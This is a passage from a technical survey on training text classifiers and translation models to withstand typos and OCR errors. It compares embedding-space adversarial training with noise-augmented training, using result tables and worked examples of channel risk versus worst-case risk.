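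FreeLB instead limits the total length of the change. In the same experiment, accuracy with this kind of limit was 70.2% at a length of 1 and collapsed to 9.4% only at a length of 10. Such a region could contain some typos that keep the token count. If the largest difference between two tokens in any of 768 coordinates is 0.106, the length of the difference is between 0.106 and 2.9, so a limit of 1 may or may not be enough. Even if the typo is inside the region, the model never trains on it. The search takes a step along the gradient, which spreads the change over all the tokens, and the model trains on the resulting point. This may make its answers more stable near that point, but the effect is not guaranteed to extend to the typo.

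### Testing on misspelled word pairs

Embedding-space training might still help a model handle typos that lie outside the region, because it could make the model more robust in general. Cohen and colleagues tested this on BLESS, a dataset where the model has to name the relation between two words. They fine-tuned DeBERTaV3 with LoRA on 1,000 clean examples and tested it on word pairs with character errors. One of the methods they compared, NEFTune, adds random noise to the embeddings instead of searching for a harmful change.

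| Training | Clean | Letter deleted | Letters swapped | Letter doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.81 | 60.67 | 56.82 | 68.51 |
| Random changes to embeddings (NEFTune) | 89.08 | 61.19 | 57.22 | 69.42 |
| Adversarial changes to embeddings (SDBN) | 89.83 | 60.84 | 57.22 | 68.66 |
| SDBN plus a search over single-character edits (SDBN-h) | 89.61 | 65.14 | 62.80 | 72.54 |

Adversarial changes to the embeddings raised accuracy on misspelled pairs by 0.2 to 0.4 points. This is not a measurable gain, because results for ordinary training and SDBN varied by about 2 to 3 points between runs. Random changes did just as well. Adding real character edits to the training raised accuracy by 4.5 points for deletions, 6.0 for swaps and 4.0 for doubled letters. These results fit the geometric argument well, since SDBN and SDBN-h differ only in whether the allowed set contains misspelled texts.

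The gains are small compared with the loss that misspellings cause. SDBN-h still scores 17 to 27 points lower on misspelled pairs than on clean ones. Word pairs are also an unusually hard case, because a model that reads only two words has no context to help it recover a misspelled one.

SDBN-h has an advantage in this test, too. Deleting, swapping and doubling letters are three of the seven types of edit it trains on, so the test measures its robustness to familiar kinds of error. The table also lacks a model trained on random single-character edits, so it is impossible to tell whether SDBN-h does better because its search finds harmful misspellings or simply because it trains on misspellings at all.

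### A picture of the region, and an appendix that disagrees with it

Cohen and colleagues support the geometric argument by plotting sentences from TREC, a set of questions, as points on a plane. Ellipses around the clean sentences represent the regions that adversarial training covers. Most sentences with a changed word fall inside an ellipse, but many with a changed character fall outside.

The plot is weak evidence because it shows only two of 768 dimensions, and points that look close in those two can be far apart in the others. The ellipses also can't be drawn to the scale of SDBN's actual limit. Deleting a word shortens the list of tokens, and replacing one with a synonym swaps one embedding for another, so both edits fall outside a region of radius 0.0001, just as a typo does.

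An appendix to the same paper suggests nearly the opposite. To justify their limit, Cohen and colleagues compared the embeddings of clean and noisy sentences, including sentences with character edits, and described the shifts as "small but bounded" and similar in size for every kind of noise. The two descriptions may be compatible if the appendix compares a single averaged vector per sentence, because averaging over twenty tokens would shrink a change in one token to a twentieth of its size. But a shift of 0.106 would still be about 0.005 after averaging, or fifty times the limit, so the typo would remain outside the region.

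Word-level edits are a more serious problem for the geometric argument. If they also lie outside the region, SDBN shouldn't help with them, but it does. On a small part of Banking77, it raised the accuracy of DeBERTaV3 with LoRA by 18.8 points on sentences with a replaced word, 18.7 with a deleted word and 17.1 with two words swapped. Accuracy on clean sentences rose even more, by 23.6 points. The training made a poorly trained classifier much better overall, including on noisy sentences. With full fine-tuning, in which all parameters can change, the gains were only 0.5 to 1.3 points.

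A better test of robustness is therefore how much a model's accuracy drops from clean text to text with errors. The table gives these drops for Cohen and colleagues' question-answering experiments, measured by F1 on TweetQA, which asks questions about tweets, and by exact match on SQuAD.

| Test | Training | Clean | With errors | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetQA, Llama 2 (7 billion), deleted characters | Ordinary | 68.1 | 51.6 | 16.5 |
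| | NEFTune | 69.3 | 55.1 | 14.2 |
| | SMART | 66.7 | 49.5 | 17.2 |
| | FreeLB | 76.6 | 60.6 | 16.0 |
| SQuAD, DeBERTaV3, deleted characters | Ordinary | 55.0 | 51.6 | 3.4 |
| | SDBN | 57.8 | 54.1 | 3.7 |
| SQuAD, Qwen2.5 (7 billion), neighbouring keys | Ordinary | 58.0 | 47.4 | 10.6 |
| | FreeLB | 53.9 | 49.3 | 4.6 |

On TweetQA, FreeLB scores 9.0 points higher than ordinary training on text with deleted characters. It also scores 8.5 points higher on clean text, so the drop caused by deletions is only 0.5 points smaller. On SQuAD, SDBN similarly gains 2.8 points on clean text and 2.5 on text with deletions.

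On Qwen2.5, by contrast, FreeLB cut the loss from neighbouring-key typos from 10.6 points to 4.6, and the loss from doubled letters from 9.7 to 4.2. About two thirds of the improvement for neighbouring keys comes from a lower score on clean text. The rest is a gain of 1.9 points on misspelled text, which is smaller than the variation between runs of about 3 points. A model that scores lower on clean text has fewer points to lose, so this is weak evidence that FreeLB protects against typos. It still shows that embedding-space training can change the loss, and that the effect depends on the model and the task.

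### How much character errors disturb the token sequence

In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) measured re-segmentation across many models. They either replaced characters with random ones or dropped words, at the same rate, and counted the token edits needed to turn the clean sequence into the noisy one. The table shows the number of edits per clean token at a rate of 10%.

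| Tokenizer | Words dropped | Characters replaced | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordPiece, as in BERT | 0.09 | 0.72 | 7.8 |
| SentencePiece, from a T5 model | 0.09 | 0.86 | 9.8 |
| GPT-2 | 0.11 | 0.71 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 6.2 |
| Llama | 0.11 | 0.69 | 6.6 |

At higher rates the ratio falls towards 4. Tao and colleagues report a factor of 4 to 10, and in places attribute it to a single character edit. That overstates the effect of one edit, because a sentence has several times as many characters as words, and a 10% rate therefore produces several times as many character errors as dropped words. By their count, one character edit changes 2.7 to 3.7 tokens and one dropped word changes 1.0 to 1.7, a ratio closer to 2 or 3.

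They then measured how quickly performance falls, first in nine sentence-embedding models, which turn a sentence into one vector and had 23 to 335 million parameters. The main test was the sentence-similarity task STS-B. The share of the clean score that remains at error rate ε roughly follows e^(−kε), where a larger k means a faster decline. Across the nine models, k was 1.41 to 1.57 for dropped words and 5.68 to 8.70 for replaced characters. The models' measured scores were 87% to 89% of their clean scores with 10% of words dropped, and 51% to 63% with 10% of characters replaced.

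Tao and colleagues also tested a second group of 18 text-generating models from nine families, including Llama, Qwen and Mistral, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. The models again responded similarly to dropped words, but their responses to character errors varied more. The same pattern held for the eight models tested with neighbouring-key slips, typical OCR confusions or swapped letters instead of random characters.

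Tao and colleagues attribute the differences to the tokenizers, which split the same misspelling in different ways. Under character errors, the spread between sentence-embedding models was 14.2%, and it fell to 5.6% and 8.6% within two groups that share a tokenizer. But models that share a tokenizer often share other features of their training too. Altıntaş and colleagues avoided this problem by training fourteen models that differ only in their tokenizer, and the models still varied in their robustness to altered text. In Tao and colleagues' test, a model that reads single characters, and so can't re-segment a word, kept 70% of its clean score, compared with 49% to 55% for three subword models trained in the same way.

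### More tokens don't always mean more harm

The number of changed tokens only partly indicates how much damage an edit does. Tao and colleagues compared edits that changed the token sequence equally and found that removing a word moved the sentence's vector about three times as far as misspelling one. Unlike a deleted word, a misspelled one still carries information that the model can use.

Researchers can separate the effect of extra tokens from that of wrong letters by splitting a correctly spelled word in an unusual way. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) describes such a control. The typo "youneg" becomes "you" and "neg", so the researchers also split the correct "young" into "y" and "oung", which gives the model two tokens without a misspelling.

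Jain and colleagues tested the effect of unusual splits and typos on OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, at successive stages of its training. They altered programming prompts and measured how far the last token's vector moved in each layer. Early in training, unusual splits moved it a long way. As training went on, the average shift shrank in every layer except the last, where it grew. Typos produced the same pattern. A large model can therefore bring a re-segmented word back towards its usual representation, even though the starting embeddings are far apart. The geometric argument concerns only the embeddings, so it shows that adversarial training doesn't train the model on such a typo, but not that the model will fail on it.

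### Training on misspelled text

Training on corrupted copies of the text works even if typos fall outside the region that embedding-space training covers, because the tokenizer splits a misspelled copy the same way it splits a real typo. Tao and colleagues replaced half of the pairs of similar sentences used to train BERT with pairs of a clean sentence and a copy with random character errors. The decay rate k fell from 8.4 to 6.2, and at a 10% error rate the model kept 59% of its clean score, up from 52%. Its score on clean text dropped slightly.

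They also fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models to sort news by topic (AG News) and classify film-review sentiment (SST-2), with and without random character errors in the training text. The table shows accuracy (%) by the share of characters replaced in the test text.

| Model and task | Training | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion, AG News | Clean text | 67 | 67 | 62 | 46 |
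| | With errors | 68 | 69 | 67 | 59 |
| 1.5 billion, SST-2 | Clean text | 90 | 79 | 71 | 57 |
| | With errors | 87 | 77 | 68 | 62 |
| 7 billion, AG News | Clean text | 76 | 76 | 76 | 61 |
| | With errors | 72 | 73 | 71 | 66 |
| 7 billion, SST-2 | Clean text | 91 | 83 | 71 | 55 |
| | With errors | 91 | 88 | 77 | 74 |

Tao and colleagues report gains of up to 19 points with clean accuracy preserved. That is true of the first and last pairs of rows, but in the two middle pairs, the models trained with errors were 2 to 5 points worse at every error rate up to 20% and better only at 30%. Replacing 30% of characters puts an error in about five in six five-letter words, far more than in ordinary typing. These experiments show that a model can learn to read heavily garbled text, but at lower error rates the benefit depends on the task and the model.

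## Why can training on the worst case leave common errors uncovered?

Charmer and SDBN-h include real misspellings in the allowed set, so they avoid the problem of distance in embedding space. But their search doesn't account for how often people make each misspelling.

Channel risk is the average loss when errors occur as often as the real channel makes them. It weights the loss on each version x′ of a text by the probability that the channel produces it:

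channel risk = average over (x, y) of [ sum over x′ of P(x′|x) · L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

Worst-case risk, which adversarial training tries to minimise, replaces this sum with the highest loss in the allowed set S(x).

A company that sorts phone reviews cares about channel risk, but worst-case risk matters more if someone is trying to get a fake review past the classifier.

### Why the worst case can be enough

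Suppose the allowed set contains every version of a text that the channel can produce, including the correct one. The channel risk for that text is the average loss over those versions, weighted by how often the channel produces each one. An average can't exceed its largest member, so channel risk is at most the worst-case risk, whatever the error frequencies are. If training reduces worst-case risk to 0.05, channel risk is at most 0.05 for any phone keyboard, laptop keyboard or future OCR engine whose errors are all in the allowed set. Training on simulated errors doesn't guarantee such a bound for a channel that differs from the simulation.

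An experiment with images comes close to this best case. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of training classifiers to withstand random noise. The table shows its results for a ResNet-18, a common image network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The noise changes each pixel value by a random amount up to a limit. The last two columns give the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under noise.

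| Training | Accuracy on clean images | Stay correct, noise up to 0.03 | Stay correct, noise up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% |
| With random noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% |

The adversarially trained model is the most stable, even though the test noise is random. But these stability figures leave out the images each model gets wrong without noise. Multiplying them by clean accuracy gives a rough overall accuracy. With noise up to 0.03, the adversarially trained model is right on about 84% of images, compared with 93% for both of the others. With noise up to 0.12, it is right on about 80%, compared with 66% for the model trained on noise and 45% for the ordinary one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that there may be little practical need for separate methods aimed at random noise. Their figures support this for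 strong noise but not for weak noise, where the loss in clean accuracy outweighs the gain in stability.

### Five corruptions of one word

The two risks can diverge during training. Suppose, for example, that a mistyped "robust" always comes out in one of five ways.

| Corruption | Probability | Loss | Contribution to channel risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| robist | 0.60 | 0.9 | 0.540 |
| robsut | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.175 |
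| robst | 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.050 |
| robusst | 0.04 | 0.4 | 0.016 |
| robzst | 0.01 | 2.0 | 0.020 |

The channel risk is 0.801 and the worst-case risk is 2.0. The search picks "robzst". If training on "robzst" cuts its loss to 0.1, channel risk falls only to 0.782, because hardly anyone types "robzst". Cutting the loss on "robist" to 0.1 instead would lower channel risk to 0.321.

However, the search runs again. "Robist" now has the highest loss, so the search picks it next. The table shows both orders, assuming that each round cuts one corruption's loss to 0.1 and leaves the others unchanged.

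| Rounds of training | Highest loss first: worst loss | Highest loss first: channel risk | Commonest first: worst loss | Commonest first: channel risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 0.801 | 2.0 | 0.801 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.782 | 2.0 | 0.321 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 0.302 | 2.0 | 0.171 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.152 | 2.0 | 0.131 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.112 | 2.0 | 0.119 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.1 | 0.100 |

Ignoring frequency therefore doesn't by itself make training fail. A search that covers every corruption and runs long enough reaches the same channel risk as training on the most common errors first, which leaves the worst loss at 2.0 until the end. By the fourth round, the search's channel risk is slightly lower. Similarly, *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) notes that training image classifiers with random noise improves their average robustness but leaves them with almost no worst-case robustness.

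Real allowed sets are much larger than the five strings in the example. With a 26-letter alphabet, 332 strings are one insertion, deletion or substitution away from "robust". Cohen and colleagues train with the worst-case search for 10 to 20 epochs, so each training sentence supplies at most 20 worst-case versions, and the edit can fall anywhere in the sentence. If a few dozen strings like "robzst" have a higher loss than "robist", training may never include "robist". The example is too pessimistic in one way, because a model that learns to read "robzst" will probably also read "robist" better. How much learning rare errors helps with common ones has to be tested experimentally.

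Some training objectives lie between the two risks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls adversarial training "overly conservative" and proposes robustness to most changes instead of all. One way to do this is to minimise the conditional value at risk, the average loss over the worst part of the distribution. In the example, the worst fifth consists of "robzst" (probability 0.01) and part of "robist" (0.19), so the average loss is (0.01 × 2.0 + 0.19 × 0.9) / 0.2 = 0.955. "Robist" receives 95% of the weight, so training addresses the common error from the start. However, this method requires knowing the error probabilities, and in *PRBench* it was no better than training with random noise. With noise up to 0.12, 68.27% of correctly classified images stayed correct, compared with 70.48% for random-noise training, and each epoch took 61 seconds instead of 3.

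### Errors outside the allowed set

The guarantee weakens if the channel makes any errors that the allowed set omits. Let m be the probability that a text arrives in a version outside the set, and let w be the worst-case error rate, the share of texts with at least one allowed version that the model gets wrong. The model's error rate on text from the channel is then at most (1 − m) · w + m, because the model might fail on every version outside the set.

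Charmer's training, for example, excludes swapped letters, which make up 28.25% of MulTypo's typos. If every text contained one MulTypo typo, a worst-case error rate of 5% on the typos covered in training would guarantee only that the model fails on at most 32% of texts. The model might still handle swaps well, but the training doesn't ensure it.

For methods that replace words with synonyms, m is close to 1 for misspelled text, so the formula guarantees nothing. The same is true of one-edit methods when an OCR engine garbles several characters in a row. A larger edit limit would cover more of these errors, but also a huge number of strings that no channel produces.

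### When the search misses the worst version

The guarantee also depends on finding the true maximum. A search that misses it gives a loss that is too low, possibly lower than the channel risk. If a search tried only insertions and deletions on "robust", the highest loss it found would be 0.5, below the channel risk of 0.801. SDBN-h can miss the maximum in the same way when it randomly draws a deletion for a sentence and never tries the other types of edit on it.

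Training against a weak search can also leave a model vulnerable to stronger ones. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions* (Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2021) describes image models that learn to withstand a single-step search but fail against one with several steps. Zhu and colleagues report a similar problem for searches with only a few steps, and it was one of their reasons for developing FreeLB.

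Even with a good search, training usually stops while worst-case risk is still high. HotFlip's adversarially trained classifier labelled only 28% of news items correctly under attack, so its worst-case error rate was at least 72%. That rate is too high to be a useful limit on how often the model fails on ordinary typos.

A model's worst-case error rate is at least as high as its error rate on random edits from the allowed set. After SDBN-h training, the word-pair classifier of Cohen and colleagues still misclassified 35% of pairs with a deleted letter. The allowed set includes deletions, so the classifier's worst-case error rate was at least 35%.

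### When the worst version means something else

Changing a text can alter its meaning and so make its original label wrong, as many of TextGrad's word replacements do. Zhu and colleagues say it is unclear how to build reliable word or character replacements without people checking them.

Searching for high losses makes training more likely to include edits that change the correct label. For example, changing one letter turns the positive review "The show is not boring" into "The show is now boring". A model that correctly classifies the new version as negative has a high loss against the original positive label, so the search tends to select that version. The better the model reads, the more likely the search is to select such edits.

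Suppose both sentences occur equally often as genuine reviews and each is in the other's allowed set. Any answer the model gives to "The show is now boring" is then wrong for one of the two. The lowest possible worst-case risk is log 2, about 0.69, and the model reaches it only by giving both sentences a 50% probability of being positive, which means guessing on two correctly typed reviews.

Channel risk leads to a more sensible answer. If a typing slip turns one sentence into the other once in a thousand times, a model that gives the literal reading a probability of 99.9% has a channel risk of about 0.008. The rare slip causes a large loss when it occurs, but it doesn't outweigh the 999 reviews typed as intended.

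This is an extreme case of a loss of accuracy that researchers have measured in image classifiers. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained models with ordinary models on four benchmarks. The adversarially trained models' accuracy on clean images was on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points lower than that of ordinary models of the same or a similar design, and 4.0 to 14.0 points lower when the designs were identical. They still made many errors under attack, with an average accuracy of 53.44% on CIFAR-10 and 46.69% on ImageNet.

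In image models, changed labels are probably not the main cause of the accuracy loss, since the pixel changes are too small for a person to notice. One explanation is that ordinary models use faint patterns that predict the label but that a tiny change can erase, so a model trained to withstand such changes can't rely on them. Adversarial training of text models in embedding space often avoids the loss, as with FreeLB's gains on GLUE, probably because the allowed changes are too small to turn one sentence into another.

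### Blur, fog and other ordinary image errors

Image researchers can directly test whether adversarial training helps with ordinary errors by using CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C and Tiny-ImageNet-C. These test sets contain images with 15 types of corruption, including noise, blur, fog and compression, at five levels of severity. Like typos, these corruptions do not depend on the model being tested.

*Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (Wang, Ding and Wang, 2026) tested ViT-B, an image transformer, with and without adversarial training. The adversarial search could change each pixel value by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over all corruptions and severities.

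| Test set | Training | Clean images | Corrupted images | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 96.26 | 86.81 | 9.45 |
| | Adversarial | 85.04 | 76.16 | 8.88 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 86.10 | 68.51 | 17.59 |
| | Adversarial | 64.14 | 52.85 | 11.29 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | Ordinary | 80.94 | 51.81 | 29.13 |
| | Adversarial | 58.82 | 28.01 | 30.81 |

Adversarial training raised CIFAR-10 accuracy from 0% to 43.60% under a 20-step search, the kind of attack it was designed for. The adversarially trained models were 11 to 24 points less accurate on ordinary corruptions, but most of that gap was already present on clean images. Corruption lowered accuracy by about the same amount in the CIFAR-10 models with and without adversarial training, and on CIFAR-100 it lowered the adversarially trained model's accuracy less. The training therefore reduced accuracy on both clean and corrupted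 images without making the models much more sensitive to corruption, except on Tiny-ImageNet, where corruption removed more than half of the adversarially trained model's clean accuracy.

The effect of adversarial training depends heavily on the size of the allowed changes. Kireev and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with several limits and tested it on CIFAR-10-C. Accuracy was 74.5% with ordinary training and 73.8% with the usual limit of 8/255. A limit of 1/255 raised it to 82.7%, while accuracy on clean images fell only from 95.1% to 93.3%. Blur and fog change an image far more than 1/255 per pixel, so training helped with errors well outside the allowed set.

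The gain was much smaller on larger photographs. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, the best limits on the size of a change raised accuracy on corrupted images from 47.5% to 47.7% or 48.4%, depending on how the researchers measured that size. On CIFAR-10-C, accuracy on fog and reduced contrast fell even with a well-chosen limit. *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions* (2020) had already found that ordinary adversarial training could greatly reduce robustness on ImageNet, especially to fog and changes in contrast.

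Kireev and colleagues also trained on images with random noise, without searching for the worst case. When every training image had noise, accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 80.5%, below their best adversarial result of 83.4%. When half of the images in each batch were clean, accuracy rose to 85.0%. The test includes random noise among its corruptions, which favours this method.

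## How is training text corrupted so that it resembles real errors?

In noise-augmented training, a model learns from each text together with a copy that contains simulated typing or OCR errors. Kireev and colleagues found that a similar mixture of clean and randomly corrupted examples worked well on images. The copy is generated at random, without a search for the most harmful version, so errors that are common in the simulation are also common in training. The method therefore lowers channel risk directly, provided the simulation matches the channel. Experiments have given conflicting results on how close that match has to be.

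### From a clean sentence to a noisy copy

*NAT* (Namysl, Behnke and Köhler, 2020) describes the procedure in detail for named entity recognition, in which a model marks the names in a text and classifies each as a person, place, organisation or something else. For every word in a training sentence, a program does the following:

1. It puts the empty symbol ε before, between and after the letters, so "dog" becomes ε d ε o ε g ε.
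2. For each of these seven symbols, it draws a replacement from the symbol's row in a confusion matrix. Most draws return the same symbol. If the o comes out as a, the word becomes "dag". If the o comes out as ε, it loses a letter, and if an ε comes out as a letter, it gains one.
3. It deletes the remaining ε symbols and joins the letters.
4. It gives the noisy word the label of the original.

Charmer uses the same slots, but searches them for the most harmful edit.

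Step 4 assumes that the errors don't change the right answer. Namysl and colleagues treat this as true up to a character error rate of about 20%. A random error can still turn "not" into "now" by chance, which may change the right answer.

Estimating a realistic confusion matrix requires paired texts that are laborious to collect, and the matrix may fit only one OCR engine. Namysl and colleagues therefore train with a simple noise model that has one setting, η. The model deletes each letter with probability η/3, replaces it with a different character with probability η/3, and inserts a random character into each gap with probability η/3. All replacement characters are equally likely. At η = 10%, the value in their main experiments, about 42% of five-letter words get at least one error.

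### What the stability loss adds

The simplest way to use the noisy copy x′ is to treat it as another training example:

augmentation objective = L(f_θ(x), y) + α · L(f_θ(x′), y)

The weight α sets how much the noisy copy counts, and Namysl and colleagues use α = 1. Their alternative, which they adapted from work on images, replaces the second term with a stability loss:

stability objective = L(f_θ(x), y) + α · D(f_θ(x), f_θ(x′))

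D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's output probabilities for the clean and noisy words, summed over the sentence. Suppose the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.9 of being a place and 0.1 of being a person, but gives the misspelling "Pavis" 0.6 and 0.4. The stability loss is 0.9 · log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.4) ≈ 0.23. The augmentation term for "Pavis" is −log 0.6 ≈ 0.51.

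The two terms differ most when the model is wrong about the clean word too. If the word is a place and the model gives both spellings a probability of only 0.2 for that label, the stability loss is zero, while the augmentation term is 1.61. The stability loss rewards consistent answers and never uses the label of the noisy copy, so the model learns the correct answer from the clean example. Virtual adversarial training uses the same divergence, but it searches over the embeddings instead of using a random misspelling.

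### Training on one kind of noise

In an influential early test, *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, Belinkov and Bisk (2017) translated TED talk transcripts from French, German and Czech into English. Their main model built each word's vector from its letters rather than from subword tokens. They measured quality with BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human one.

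Belinkov and Bisk corrupted the source text in several ways, including scrambling all the letters of every word and replacing one letter in every word with one from a neighbouring key. For natural noise, they collected misspellings from Wikipedia's edit history and from corrected essays, and replaced every word that had an entry in the list. This changed about 40% of the words in the French test. For each kind of noise, they made one corrupted copy of the training text and trained on it instead of the clean text. They call this black-box adversarial training, but it is a form of noise-augmented training because it doesn't search for errors that make the model fail.

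The table gives the French results in BLEU. Rows show the training text and columns the test text.

| Training text | Clean | Scrambled letters | Neighbouring keys | Natural misspellings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Scrambled letters | 39.5 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Neighbouring keys | 38.5 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Natural misspellings | 28.8 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| Scrambled letters and neighbouring keys | 39.2 | 39.1 | 38.2 | 18.7 |
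| All three | 37.0 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

Training on one kind of noise protected the model against that kind and almost no other. A model trained on keyboard slips was no better at natural misspellings than one trained only on clean text. Mixing noises, with one kind drawn at random for each sentence, produced a model that handled every kind in the mix, though it scored a few points lower on each than a model trained on that kind alone. But a mix of the two artificial noises raised the score on natural misspellings only from 17.4 to 18.7. In German the score rose from 14.0 to 15.6, and in Czech it fell from 10.2 to 8.7.

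Belinkov and Bisk concluded that natural errors are too rich for such simple simulations to capture. They examined about 40 German misspellings by hand and found that 34% followed the sound of the word, like "Tud" for "Tut", and 32% had missing letters. Their artificial noise produced neither kind of error, so by their account, generating good training noise would require knowledge of how a language sounds.

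### A mixture of simple random edits

Two years later, Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion on the same translation task. During training, each word had a 60% chance of staying unchanged and a 10% chance of each of four edits: deleting a random letter, inserting one, replacing one or swapping two adjacent letters. The program drew new edits on every pass through the data. It didn't use a keyboard layout, a list of misspellings or information about how often people make each error.

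They then tested on natural misspellings from the same kinds of source as Belinkov and Bisk, at two rates.

| Source language | Words misspelled in the test | BLEU, clean training | BLEU, training with random edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 0% | 34.2 | 33.5 |
| | 10% | 27.9 | 31.3 |
| | 39% | 12.5 | 23.3 |
| French | 0% | 39.6 | 39.9 |
| | 13% | 30.5 | 34.1 |
| | 54% | 11.5 | 19.4 |
| Czech | 0% | 27.5 | 27.1 |
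| | 6% | 24.3 | 24.9 |
| | 25% | 16.6 | 18.9 |

Training with random edits recovered between 19% and 54% of the score lost to misspellings, and changed the score on clean text by less than one point. The model still lost a great deal at the higher error rates. Random edits gave no protection on Reddit posts, where BLEU went from 21.1 to 20.6 for English to French and from 23.6 to 24.1 for French to English. Karpukhin and colleagues point out that Reddit posts contain few misspellings. The posts are difficult because they contain slang, new words and shortenings such as "catho" for "catholique", which are many edits away from the standard spelling.

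### Why the two results differ

German gives the fairest comparison, because about 40% of the words were misspelled in each test. Models trained on clean text had similar scores on the two tests, 14.0 and 12.5. Training on artificial noise raised these to 15.6 and 23.3, respectively.

Karpukhin and colleagues attribute the difference to the kinds of edit. Belinkov and Bisk rearranged and replaced letters but never removed or added any. Removing a letter changes a word's length and shifts every letter after it. To test this, Karpukhin and colleagues trained models with one kind of edit at a time, and then with all but one kind.

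| Edits in training | BLEU, only this edit | BLEU, all edits except this one |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 17.4 | 15.0 |
| Insertion | 15.0 | 18.8 |
| Substitution | 12.0 | 20.2 |
| Swap | 14.0 | 23.1 |

Substitution alone did not help the German model, which fits the failure of neighbouring-key noise two years earlier. Deletion mattered most. A single edit corrupted 10% of the words and the full mix of four corrupted 40%, so the difference between them also reflects the amount of noise. But the four mixes in the right-hand column presumably all corrupted 30%, and their scores range from 15.0 to 23.1, so the choice of edits matters even when the amount is the same. Tao and colleagues found that for sentence embeddings, too, a mixture of noises protected against character errors just as well as character noise alone.

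The share of clean text in training probably explains why one model got worse on clean inputs and the other didn't. Belinkov and Bisk kept no clean copy of the training text, and scrambling or keyboard noise changed almost every word. Their French model lost 3 to 4 points on clean text, while the model trained on 60% clean words lost nothing. Part of the gap could also come from the networks, since one study used a recurrent network and the other a transformer, and nobody ran both training recipes on the same network.

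The high score for training on natural misspellings, 36.0 in the French table, also probably reflects memorised misspellings more than a general ability to read them. Belinkov and Bisk drew the training and test errors from the same list. They found that test text with natural misspellings contained about as many words the model had never seen as clean text did, which suggests that the model had already met most of the misspelled forms. When Karpukhin and colleagues trained on one part of the list and tested on the other, the model behaved much like one trained without noise. A fixed list of real errors has little variety, whereas random edits give the model a new string almost every time.

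Realism may still matter for some errors. A single deletion, insertion, substitution or swap accounts for 66% of the German misspellings, 55% of the Czech and 36% of the French. Czech recovered less of its lost score than French, even though more of its misspellings were this simple. Most of the simple Czech errors were substitutions, which made up 42% of all Czech misspellings, and Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that random substitutions may imitate them badly. Czech writers tend to confuse particular letters, such as z and s.

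### Matching the amount of noise

In both translation studies, a program chose at random among the listed misspellings and inserted them at a rate the experimenters set, so neither study tested on errors at their natural frequency. In *Understanding Model Robustness to User-generated Noisy Texts*, Náplava, Popel and colleagues (2021) came closer by estimating error rates from texts that annotators had corrected, including school essays, learners' writing and web discussions. Their program imitates missing accents, misspellings, common wrong phrases, and errors in capitalization, word endings, punctuation, spacing and word order. The error rates ranged from about 5% of words for English-speaking students to 22% for adult learners of Czech.

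They trained a Czech–English translation system on a mixture of clean text and text corrupted in this way, and tested it on 2,223 sentences that people had typed into a translation website. BLEU on these sentences was 43.3 with clean training and 47.0 with noise. On hand-corrected versions of the same sentences, it was 50.9 with clean training and 50.5 with noise. The errors therefore lowered the clean-trained system's score by 7.6 points and the noise-trained system's by 3.5. Because the test sentences contain real errors at the rate people made them, this is the most direct evidence here that noise-augmented training lowers channel risk.

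Náplava and colleagues also varied the amount of noise in training, using a program that analyses Czech grammar. For each of four groups of writers, the program did best when its training text contained errors at about the group's own rate. They conclude that the amount of noise matters far more than the mix of error types. Their main evidence, though, comes from a model trained on clean text, whose scores fell at similar speeds whichever group's errors they inserted. They didn't train on plain random edits at the same rates, so we can't tell from the experiment whether estimating the mix of error types was worth the effort.

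### Plain noise against OCR errors and misspellings

Namysl and colleagues trained with the plain noise model and tested on other kinds of errors. For OCR errors, they estimated a confusion matrix from documents read by the OCR engine Tesseract and drew test errors from it. For misspellings, they used two published lists, one of them from Belinkov and Bisk. The table shows F1 on English news for two models. FLAIR is a character-level language model, here combined with GloVe word vectors.

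| Model | Training | Clean | OCR errors | Misspellings, Belinkov and Bisk's list | Misspellings, other list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAIR | Ordinary | 92.1 | 76.4 | 75.1 | 87.6 |
| | Augmentation | 92.6 | 84.8 | 83.6 | 90.5 |
| | Stability loss | 92.0 | 84.4 | 82.4 | 90.2 |
| BERT | Ordinary | 90.9 | 68.2 | 65.7 | 85.1 |
| | Augmentation | 90.8 | 79.3 | 75.4 | 86.2 |
| | Stability loss | 91.0 | 78.2 | 73.5 | 86.5 |

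With augmentation, BERT regained about half of the performance it had lost to OCR errors, even though only the layers on top of the frozen pre-trained model learned from the noisy copies. Its scores on clean text barely changed. The stability loss helped nearly as much as augmentation in most tests and slightly more in a few. It seems to offer little beyond augmentation when every training text has a label. Namysl and colleagues didn't combine the two methods.

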